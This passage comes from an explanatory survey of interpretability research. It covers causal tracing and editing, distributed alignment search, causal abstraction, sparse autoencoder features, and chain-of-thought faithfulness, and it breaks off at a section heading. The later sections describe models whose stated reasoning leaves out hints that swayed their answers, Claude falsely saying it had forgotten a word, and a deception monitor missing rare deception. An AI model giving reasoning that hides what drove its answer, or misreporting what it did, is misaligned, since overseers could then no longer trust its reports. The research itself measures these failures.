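On average, edits in layer 6 achieved 99% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability, and edits in every other layer tested except the last achieved over 96%. Many facts had their largest tracing effects well away from layer 6, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but editing layer 6 still changed them. Because edits succeeded almost uniformly, there was little variation for tracing to explain, which could make the low correlation look more damning than it is. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored edits on reworded prompts and on whether facts about similar subjects stayed unchanged.

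They also tried erasing facts and strengthening them, since knowing a fact's location might help more with those tasks. Across all their variants and editing methods, adding the tracing effect as a predictor alongside the layer explained at most another 3.2% of the variance. The relationship was clearest when the edit had to make the model answer a noised prompt correctly. This matches the setup of causal tracing but has little practical use.

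Hase and colleagues defend causal tracing on the grounds that it shows where information about a fact is present as the model processes a prompt, whereas editing shows where changing the parameters can alter the answer. They credit tracing with revealing the importance of the subject's last token, where ROME does work better than elsewhere. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any fact. If so, it is less surprising that edits succeed in many layers, but a successful edit in one layer is also poor evidence that the fact was there before.

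The tracing results establish that restoring certain activations can recover a fact after noise has hidden it. The claim that those layers store the fact needed a further control: editing each fact in layers where tracing had found little effect. Hase and colleagues ran that control, and the edits worked there too. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) still used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit in a two-layer model.

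### A direction the model may not use

Researchers can also patch part of a layer's activations. A layer's activations form a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. If a model represents a feature as a direction in that space, patching along the direction should change the feature and leave everything else alone. For a direction v of length 1, the patched activation is

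patched = a + (p′ − p)v

where a is the current run's activation, p is its position along v, and p′ is the position along v in the run that supplies the new value. A method called distributed alignment search (DAS) finds v by training, adjusting it until the patch changes the model's output as intended.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this search can find a direction the model doesn't normally use. They illustrated the problem with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units, whose values are x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the first unit has no effect on it. Suppose the current input is 1 and the patch comes from a run with input 5.

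| Change | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Patch the third unit | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Patch along the sum of the first two units | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The last patch has the same effect as the second patch, but it doesn't touch the unit that normally carries the signal. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, while the second unit could affect the output but is dormant, always at zero. Patching along a direction that combines these two units takes the difference between the inputs from the first and writes part of it into the second.

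Makelov and colleagues looked for such a direction in GPT-2 small. In the indirect object circuit, the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers that use this signal are mostly in layers 9 and 10. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8, which sits between these two groups of heads. That MLP has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in its hidden space are disconnected from the rest of the model.

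DAS still found a direction there. The table compares it with a direction from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Each percentage is how much a patch reduced the model's average preference for the right name, so 100% removes that average preference and higher values reverse it.

| Patch | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
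| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The three patches have similar effects in the residual stream, but in the MLP, removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect, even though that part cannot influence the output on its own. Replacing the MLP's entire activation slightly strengthens the preference for the right name. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's parameters with random numbers and found a direction with an even larger effect, so the patch didn't depend on anything the MLP had learned.

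They found the same pattern for facts. In GPT-2 XL, patching one direction in an MLP changed the model's completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome", but the change disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of that direction. They then showed that a ROME edit is roughly equivalent to a similar intervention on one direction. Without its disconnected part, that intervention raised the new answer's probability by less than a thousandth of the possible increase. An edit can apparently make the model produce the new answer by changing a layer that never stored the old one, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts almost anywhere in the model.

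In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), several developers of DAS accept that such directions exist but reject the word "illusion". They see these directions as facts about how the network represents information, and think a good method should be able to discover them.

They also argue that the test for an illusion rejects directions that everyone accepts. The third unit of the toy network plainly carries the signal, but when they remove the disconnected part of its direction, the patched output falls from 5 to 1.8. It falls only because the remaining part is shorter than length 1. Rescaling that part to length 1, as the patching formula requires, brings the output back to 5. The same rescaling also restores the output for the suspect direction, because the network's output depends on only one direction in its hidden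 space. The toy network therefore can't settle the dispute, and Makelov and colleagues had themselves called its distinction between faithful and dormant directions artificial. It does show that unusual activations aren't the problem in themselves, since no input produces the values 1, 0, 5 either.

The reply's objections to the evidence from GPT-2 are more substantial. The MLP patch made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, and Wu and colleagues consider this a failure to find any structure. They add that a percentage reduction in preference can be misleading. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, its lead over the other name roughly halves, but the model's answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a 46.7% reduction is large for one component, because several components usually share a signal and three such shifts would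 change the answer.

Wu and colleagues also object that each direction in the fact experiment came from a single pair of facts and was tested on that same pair. Success on that test may show only that a patch can produce the other prompt's answer. This is a fair criticism of any claim to have found a general representation of facts. It is less damaging to Makelov and colleagues, who were showing that a successful patch doesn't establish such a representation.

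The two groups largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2, patches changed the answer as intended about 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, and they too concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the names' positions. The groups disagree about what to call a direction that works only when someone patches it. The direction is a real property of the model in the sense that intervening on it changes what GPT-2 does, but the results of patching the entire MLP and of randomising its parameters are both evidence against GPT-2 normally using it to choose the name. The 46.7% result alone shows that moving along this direction shifts the model's preference. Claiming that the model represents the names' positions there also requires those two controls.

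### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers use causal abstraction to explain more than a single direction in activation space. They write down an algorithm with named variables, look for the part of the network that corresponds to each variable, and check whether changing that part has the same effect as changing the variable in the algorithm.

The check is called an interchange intervention. Suppose a model has to say whether a price lies within a range, and the proposed algorithm has a variable for whether the price is above the lower limit. The base input asks about $3.50 and a range of $1.30 to $8.55, so the variable is true and the answer is "yes". A second input, the source, asks about $1.00 and a range of $2.00 to $6.00, so the variable is false. Copying "false" from the source into the algorithm's run on the base input changes its answer to "no". The researcher then copies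 the corresponding activations between the network's two runs and checks whether its answer also becomes "no". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the two agree:

IIA = swaps with matching outputs / all swaps

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied this test to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on this same task. They used an extended version of DAS that learns both a rotation of the activations and how many rotated coordinates to assign to each variable. They compared four algorithms, each of which would solve the task perfectly, but Alpaca answered only 85% of the questions correctly.

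| Algorithm | Best IIA | Approximate IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Check the lower limit, then combine with the upper limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Check both limits separately, then combine | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Compare the price's distance from the midpoint with half the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Treat the range as a single variable | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The two algorithms that check limits did clearly better, and their learned alignments carried over to new conditions. The lower-limit alignment, trained on one price range, scored 0.95 on another. The alignment for both limits scored 0.83 when irrelevant text came before the question, and the same when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no".

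Wu and colleagues wrote that Alpaca "achieves near-perfect task performance *because* it implements a simple algorithm". "Near-perfect" is generous for 85%, though Alpaca did reach about 94% on fixed price ranges. The test also doesn't fully support "because". High IIA shows that swapping the chosen coordinates changes Alpaca's answers much as the algorithm predicts, but it doesn't rule out other algorithms that predict the same answers. Two of the four candidates did well. These two are compatible, since one leaves the upper limit's check unspecified, but the scores can't show how many other compatible or rival descriptions would do as well. Later in the paper, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect score would identify a correct structure but "perhaps not the only correct abstraction". In their 2024 reply, they say more carefully that a perfect score makes the algorithm a faithful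 explanation of the network's behaviour under the interventions performed.

The search could also create the match. The rotation has 16.8 million adjustable parameters, and training adjusts them to maximise agreement with the algorithm. Lin and Liu point out that the paper didn't state the assumption that such a search finds real alignments instead of statistical artefacts. But Wu and colleagues tested this assumption at the request of reviewers, by running the search on the first layer of an untrained network of the same design. Scores ranged from 0% to 69%, while always giving the most frequent answer would score 66%. Unlike Alpaca's alignment, the untrained network's fell to 0% on all the tests with new conditions. The 69% would look impressive without these comparisons, since the two rejected algorithms scored only slightly higher.

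### When the mapping can do anything

A rotation can only find variables that the network represents along straight directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and networks may represent some concepts in more complicated ways. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the researcher may use any reversible mapping between the activations and the algorithm's variables. They proved that a perfect match then exists between any network and any algorithm, given five assumptions:

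- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activations.
- Every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network already solves the task.

The mapping can work much like a lookup table. Because each input produces different activations, a sufficiently complicated mapping can assign each input the value that the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, the mapping must turn the altered values back into activations, and it can use any activations that produce the output the algorithm requires, even ones that no input would produce. Under the five assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task therefore passes, so a perfect score is no reason to prefer one over another.

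The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. Their algorithm had one variable, for the order in which the names appear. With a small reversible neural network as the mapping, IIA was close to 100% even for models with random parameters. Pythia's developers also published versions from different stages of training, so the mappings could be tested as a model learned. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible mapping scored almost perfectly throughout training. A model with random parameters has no learned procedure for choosing a name, so the mapping must have supplied one.

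The choice of mapping also affected where the algorithm appeared to be located. In a small network trained to compare two pairs of inputs, linear mappings matched the algorithm well in the early layers but much less well in the third. With a flexible mapping, all three layers scored nearly perfectly. Even an untrained version of the network scored above 80%.

Flexible mappings don't always succeed in practice. For the small network, an algorithm that first copies one of the inputs stayed at about 50% with every mapping the researchers used. They attribute this to the limited capacity of their mapping, since the theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists but not that training will find it.

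### Restrictions that make the score informative

The most common restriction is to allow only linear mappings such as rotations. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the score for linear mappings rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, so it reflected something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues recommend this restriction when there is reason to think the model represents the variables linearly. They couldn't justify it in general, and linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that these mappings can also learn part of the task. The disconnected direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2's MLP was also linear. They consider the residual stream a safer place to search, because no earlier signal can bypass it.

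Testing on new content is a more direct safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible mapping's score dropped sharply. This drop had not appeared when they tested on new sentences with the same names. The new content should therefore differ in whatever the mapping could have memorised, such as the names in this task or the price range and answer words in Alpaca's task.

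Researchers can also fit the same kind of mapping to a network with random parameters and report how much better it does on the trained network. They can also report how the score changes as the mapping becomes more complex, though they still have to decide how much complexity to allow. Researchers who train probes argued over the same trade-off for years without settling it, and Sutter and colleagues conclude that the choice has to depend on the case.

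The Alpaca study meets several of these conditions. It used a rotation, tested the result on new price ranges and answer words, and made at least a limited comparison with an untrained network. The results of Sutter and colleagues therefore don't overturn the study, but they do mean that its score counts as evidence only because it meets those conditions. None of them tests whether Alpaca needs the variables it was matched to. To test that, researchers would have to remove the aligned coordinates, instead of swapping their values, and see whether the model could still judge the price.

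## Sparse autoencoder features described as monosemantic

In the Alpaca study, researchers chose a variable and then searched the network for it. With a sparse autoencoder, training first produces thousands or millions of candidate features, and researchers then work out what each one represents. They use sparse autoencoders because single neurons are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a feature that responds to a single concept monosemantic.

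The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A network with more concepts to represent than neurons may give each concept its own overlapping combination of neurons. Each concept would then be a direction in activation space, and a large enough dictionary of directions might recover them all. But "monosemantic" also has a weak reading, that one description covers the text that activates a feature, and a strong reading, that the feature is one of the units the model computes with.

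### What the training rewards

Let x be a layer's activations at one token. The encoder gives each feature i an activation fᵢ(x), which is never negative. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by that activation and adds up the results:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here b is a learned constant. If every direction has length 1, training minimises the average over many tokens of

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

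The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that keeps most features at zero, and λ sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy. Neither term measures the model's output or whether a person could interpret the features.

The sparsity penalty excludes many of the equally accurate mixtures described earlier, but it can also favour the wrong features. Suppose a model represents the word "the" and physics text with two perpendicular vectors of length 1. When "the" appears in a physics text, x is the sum of the two vectors.

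| Dictionary | Active features | Error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the"; physics | Both, at 1 each | 0 | 2λ |
| "the"; physics; "the" in physics | Only the combined one, at √2 | 0 | 1.41λ |

The second dictionary has the lower loss, although this model keeps the two concepts separate. A smaller dictionary might get the right answer because it has no room for the combined feature. Bricken and colleagues ran into this problem. One of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred features for "the" in different contexts, and they suspected that the penalty might be producing too much sparsity. They still thought the model probably uses combined features to some extent, because these allow sharper predictions about the next word. The loss can't show whether it does, because the combined feature would lower the loss either way.

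### What the two Anthropic papers claimed

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on it and analysed one with 4,096 features in detail. They said their most important claim was that the features were "significantly more monosemantic than neurons".

One of these features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature. The share is 98% among the strongest activations and 25% among the weakest. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, had a feature whose activations correlated with this one at 0.91. Across all features in the dictionary, the median correlation with the closest match in the second model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

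Bricken and colleagues had picked the Arabic feature because it was easy to analyse, so they also tested a wider range of features. One team member rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and 0 meant that the rater couldn't form a hypothesis. The team also trained an autoencoder on a version of the transformer with shuffled parameters. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, such as "file", and the team could make little sense of the others.

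This evidence supports the comparison with neurons, but Bricken and colleagues were cautious about stronger claims. They took an "agnostic position" on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They didn't believe their features were completely monosemantic, because weak activations might carry other meanings. They also doubted that there was always a correct number of features to find. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), the web announcement of their paper, uses less cautious wording. It refers to "machinery that lets us find these units", which suggests that the units already exist in the model.

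Later critics have sometimes described these details inaccurately. Lin and Liu write that Bricken and colleagues attributed behaviour to features in GPT-2, a larger model than the one they actually studied, and assumed those features couldn't be broken down further. Bricken and colleagues' paper has no formal list of assumptions, so the complaint about disclosure is valid. But the paper discusses at length how features split into finer ones as the dictionary grows, and it presents an underlying set of "true features" as a conjecture.

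*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. The three autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, though about 65% of the features in the largest never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model identified itself as the bridge. Another feature responded to errors in computer code. Raising it made the model report an error in correct code, and lowering it made the model ignore a real bug.

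Templeton and colleagues called such steering results compelling evidence that their interpretations match how the model uses the features, but steering alone cannot support a claim that strong. Setting a feature to ten times its maximum shows that the direction can change the output, but no ordinary text puts the model in that state. Some of their other experiments support the claim better. In one, the model had to complete a sentence about how John feels after he says he wants to be alone. The researchers switched off each active feature in turn. Of the two that mattered most for "sad" over "happy", one responded to a wish for solitude and the other to sadness. Both had been active at their normal levels, so the result is evidence that the model used them for that prompt.

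Templeton and colleagues included extensive caveats in the paper. They warned that a feature for deception doesn't show that a model deceives, since a model can represent lies without telling any. They found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could name them all. They also wrote that they had no clear "ground truth" objective and used reconstruction and sparsity as proxies for interpretability. They opened the original web version by reporting "high-quality features", but ended the abstract of the version they posted in May 2026 by acknowledging that they lack rigorous ways to tell whether the features capture the model's computations.

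### Scoring descriptions automatically

Nobody can read through millions of features, so researchers have language models describe and score them. Bills and colleagues introduced the usual procedure in 2023:

1. A language model sees passages in which a feature activates and writes a short description of what they have in common.
2. A model that sees only the description predicts how strongly the feature will activate on each token of some new text.
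3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

Newer versions replace the prediction with a classification task that takes less compute. In "detection", the model picks out the passages that activate the feature. In "fuzzing", each passage has some tokens marked, and the model judges whether they are the ones that activate the feature.

The choice of test passages affects how demanding the score is. Bills and colleagues combined the passages that activated a neuron most strongly with random ones. For a feature that is nearly always off, this mostly tests whether the description can separate large activations from zero. Bricken and colleagues sampled across the whole range of activation because many neurons look monosemantic when only their strongest activations are checked. They also had Claude use each description to guess which tokens the feature makes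 more likely to come next. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% by chance. This second test gives some evidence of the feature's effect on the output, which the usual score doesn't measure.

Joshi and colleagues place automatic interpretability scores at association, the lowest of Pearl's levels. A high score means the description predicts when the feature activates. It doesn't confirm that the feature has any causal role, or that the model treats the described concept as a unit.

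Huang and colleagues proposed two stricter tests in 2023. The first checks whether a neuron activates on all the text its description covers and only on that text. The second checks whether intervening on the neuron changes behaviour that depends on the described concept. They applied both tests to GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the interventions had little or no effect of the expected kind. Because the tests were run on neurons, the results are stronger evidence against the score than against autoencoder features. Features would still have to pass the same tests, and the two Anthropic papers covered only part of them. Templeton and colleagues showed that randomly chosen features were more specific than neurons, which bears on whether a feature activates only on the described text. They found it hard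 to measure whether a feature activates on all such text, and mainly checked that the Golden Gate Bridge feature activated on Wikipedia's introduction to the bridge in various languages.

### Random models and random dictionaries

Adebayo and colleagues had tested saliency maps by randomising the underlying network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied this test to autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the parameters with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They then trained autoencoders on both the trained and the random models and scored 100 features from each by fuzzing. As a control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of each word, with new noise every time a word appeared.

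In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random was wider in small models, which fits with Bricken and colleagues' results from a one-layer network. A random network can't predict text, so its features can't be units of any learned computation, but a language model could still describe when they activate. Sutter and colleagues similarly found algorithms in random networks when they used flexible mappings.

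Heap and colleagues found that features in random and trained models differed in how widely their activation was spread over different tokens. In random models, features tended to respond to one token or a few, at every depth. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if those layers represent more abstract concepts. An average score over many features can hide this difference, because a feature that activates on every "file" is easy to describe and gets a high score. Heap and colleagues suggest that the text already contains sparse structure and that even a random network passes it on. They recommend keeping the score but reporting it with a random baseline and a measure of abstractness.

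Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. One version fixed the feature directions at random values, another did the same to the encoder, and a third, "soft-frozen" version let each direction move only a limited distance from its random start. They tested these versions mainly on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with dictionaries of 73,728 features.

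| Test | Fully trained autoencoder | Frozen baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Because these differences are so small, a score of 0.90 is weak evidence that the training found meaningful directions. But they don't show that the trained directions are no better than random ones. In the soft-frozen version, which matched the trained autoencoder on interpretability, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. That limit still allows a direction to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a target that was at right angles to its starting point. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions usually have a similarity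 within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.6 is far above chance, and the soft-frozen features had plenty of room to learn.

In another experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained four types of autoencoder on artificial activations, each made by adding up about 20 of 3,200 chosen directions. They therefore knew which directions the autoencoders should find. When some directions appeared much more often than others, as concepts do in real text, all four types reconstructed about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which allows only a fixed number of features to be active at once, recovered 43%.

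When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 directions, while one of the other types found only 3 and still reconstructed about two-thirds of the variance. Sparse autoencoders can therefore find true features under favourable conditions, but the reconstruction score doesn't show whether they have. The artificial data also follows the superposition hypothesis exactly. If real models represent some concepts in other ways, recovering their features could be even harder, and there may be no definite set of true features to recover.

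### Dictionaries of different sizes

If features were the model's basic units, a larger dictionary should add missing units and leave the existing ones unchanged. Leask and colleagues tested this in 2025 by inserting features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one trained on the same model. According to Lin and Liu, about a third of the larger dictionary's features were absent from the smaller one. Leask and colleagues also trained another autoencoder on the feature directions and found that features from large dictionaries could often be broken down into simpler ones.

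Lin and Liu conclude that the assumption of a recoverable true dictionary "fails empirically". The missing third is weak evidence for this, because a small dictionary may be incomplete. Templeton and colleagues had already found a group of earthquake features in their two larger dictionaries that had no counterpart in the smallest. The second finding, that some features break down into others, is stronger evidence because such features are hard to regard as basic units. In Templeton and colleagues' work, a single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary similarly became two in the next and eleven in the largest, and nothing in the model shows which number is right.

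Feature splitting doesn't make the features arbitrary. In Bricken and colleagues' experiment, dictionaries for two separately trained transformers matched better than they would have if the autoencoder could return any set of directions. But the dictionaries had the same size and training settings, so the match shows that the procedure is repeatable without showing that the model itself represents features at that level of detail. Barez and colleagues list splitting among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders, along with duplicate features and features that change with the random initialization.

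### Whether useful features need to be true units

Many researchers who accept these criticisms still defend autoencoders as tools, because features could help people explore or steer a model even if they are not its real units. This view is compatible with Bricken and colleagues' agnosticism and fits the pragmatic approach described earlier.

The defence works best for exploration. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary it split into three. One preferred letters and one preferred digits, but the third had no obvious rule until they examined the strings and found that it responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. They hadn't thought to look for this distinction, so they couldn't have trained a probe for it. They could check it by decoding the strings, whether or not the feature is a basic unit.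 Such a check is necessary because, as Heap and colleagues' results show, a convincing description may reflect a pattern in the text that even an untrained network would pass on.

The effects of steering can also be measured without a theory of true units. Claude can't forget a word on request, but when Templeton and colleagues asked it to, it replied that it had. They found that a feature for inner conflict was active just before the answer. When they increased the feature's activation, Claude's reply included the word and stated that it couldn't forget. In most of their case studies, steering with features worked, but steering with directions computed from the difference between a few contrasting examples failed. They cautioned that the second method might do better with more examples. The success of steering is still poor evidence that the autoencoder has found the right features, because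 Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders did equally well at targeted edits.

The evidence that autoencoder features are useful in practice is weakest for detecting known concepts. In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes that read autoencoder features with ordinary probes and other simple methods on more than 100 classification datasets. They included conditions where good features should help most, such as scarce data and mislabelled examples. The autoencoder probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to the simple methods didn't consistently improve results. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results that year for detecting harmful intent in prompts. A plain linear probe did better than one that read autoencoder features on kinds of prompt that the probes hadn't been trained on, and the team made autoencoders a lower priority.

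The linear probe's better performance doesn't prove that the features are artefacts, because the probe can use everything in the activations, including whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. But the features were defended as useful, and the probe, a simpler tool, was more useful for detection. Anyone who already has labelled examples of what they want to detect has little reason to start with an autoencoder.

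Without labels, an autoencoder may be the only way to notice a concept, but finding no active feature for a concept is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. Templeton and colleagues found that whether a dictionary contains a concept depends on how often the concept appears in the training text. They estimated that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary of around a billion working features, and their largest had about 12 million. The model could also express such a concept through a combination of broader features, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together point to New York City. A monitor that watches for a feature labelled "deception" could therefore miss a rare kind of deception that the model represents in some other way.

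## Faithfulness of a model's own stated reasoning

Anyone can read a language model's stated reasoning without access to its activations. The model writes a chain of thought before its answer, which can therefore influence the answer. It writes a post hoc explanation after answering, when a user asks why it gave that answer, so the explanation may describe what caused the answer but can't have contributed to it.

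Researchers describe both free-text explanations and chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness dates from the debate over attention and highlighted words. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied it to chains of thought in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses the word for highlights, free-text explanations and chains of thought.

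For chains of thought, "faithful" has two meanings that can conflict. Suppose a question comes with a note saying that a professor favours answer B. The model writes a flawed argument for B that doesn't mention the professor, and then answers B. Without the argument, it would have answered A. The argument is faithful in the sense that the answer depended on it, but unfaithful in the sense that it leaves out why the model argued for B.

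### Whether the answer depends on the text

Lanham and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested how much a 175-billion-parameter model's answers depended on its stated reasoning, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut each chain of thought short after every sentence and asked the model for an answer each time. The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

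The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those people own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The researchers changed 24% to 20% and let the model continue. It arrived at 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%, so in this case its answer clearly depended on the written reasoning.

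Lanham and colleagues write in their abstract that larger models "produce less faithful reasoning on most tasks we study", but they measured how often reasoning changed a model's answer. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. The larger model got 96% of the easiest science questions right without any reasoning, so there was little for reasoning to change. Reasoning that a model doesn't need may still accurately describe how it answers, and the researchers note that reasoning written after the answer is settled can be faithful. They also state that they had no ground truth about the model's real process, and they present each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure.

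### The hint test

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested whether a model's chain of thought includes what influenced its answer. They added biasing features to difficult reasoning questions, such as a suggested answer or a set of example questions whose answer was always option (A). The models' answers shifted towards those the features favoured, but their chains of thought contained justifications for these answers and no mention of the features.

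Many later studies have used versions of this test. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, describes a typical procedure:

1. Ask the model questions without a hint and keep those it answers correctly.
2. Ask them again with a hint that suggests a wrong answer.
3. Keep the questions on which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Have a second model judge whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint's influence.

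score = switches with an acknowledgement / all switches

Starting from correct answers makes it likely that the hint caused the switch. *CRoS* also uses open-ended questions, so the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer.

The score doesn't measure how often a model follows hints. Suppose one model follows the hint on 200 of 1,000 questions and acknowledges it on 50, while another follows it on 20 and acknowledges it on 4. The first model scores higher, 25% to 20%, even though it followed the hint without acknowledging it 150 times and the second did so only 16 times. If a model almost never follows hints, there are too few cases to score. Anthropic gave this as a reason its own hint tests had become less informative for Claude Opus 4. A LessWrong post responds with the title *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work*.

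### Rates for reasoning models

Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before answering. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these models by adding six kinds of hint to general-knowledge and graduate-level science questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

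*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged sycophancy hints, which appeal to someone's opinion, in 53.9% of cases and consistency hints in 35.5%.

These figures depend heavily on the method used to decide whether a text acknowledges the hint. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 chains of thought. The first searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested". The second did the same and then passed the remaining texts to a panel of three language models. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

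| Model | Phrase search | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by another. The classifiers disagreed most about sycophancy hints, where 883 texts passed the panel method but failed with Claude, and only 2 did the reverse. A text can mention the professor's opinion and then argue for the same answer on other grounds. The phrase search then finds a mention, but Claude may not find that the opinion was given as a reason. The figures vary enough that a single percentage means little without the rule for counting. Anthropic's 39% for DeepSeek-R1 isn't directly comparable with them because it came from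 different prompts and another version of the model.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, used a stricter rule. Their cues revealed a user's preference, such as a political leaning, and the chain of thought had to state a decision to tailor the answer to that preference, not just mention the preference. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in data returned by a tool, such as an email search. It either summarised the preference or left the model to infer it from the raw material.

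All 15 open-weight models stated the decision more often when the cue was in the user's message rather than a tool result, and when it was explicit. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, even though the cue was worded identically in both. Hint tests normally put the hint in the user's message, so their rates may not apply to models that gather information through tools. The absolute rates are less certain because the study counts any answer that matches the preference. It excludes cases where the model took a firm position without the cue, but some of the remaining answers may match by coincidence. In those cases, a chain of thought that doesn't mention tailoring would be accurate.

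### What a missing mention leaves open

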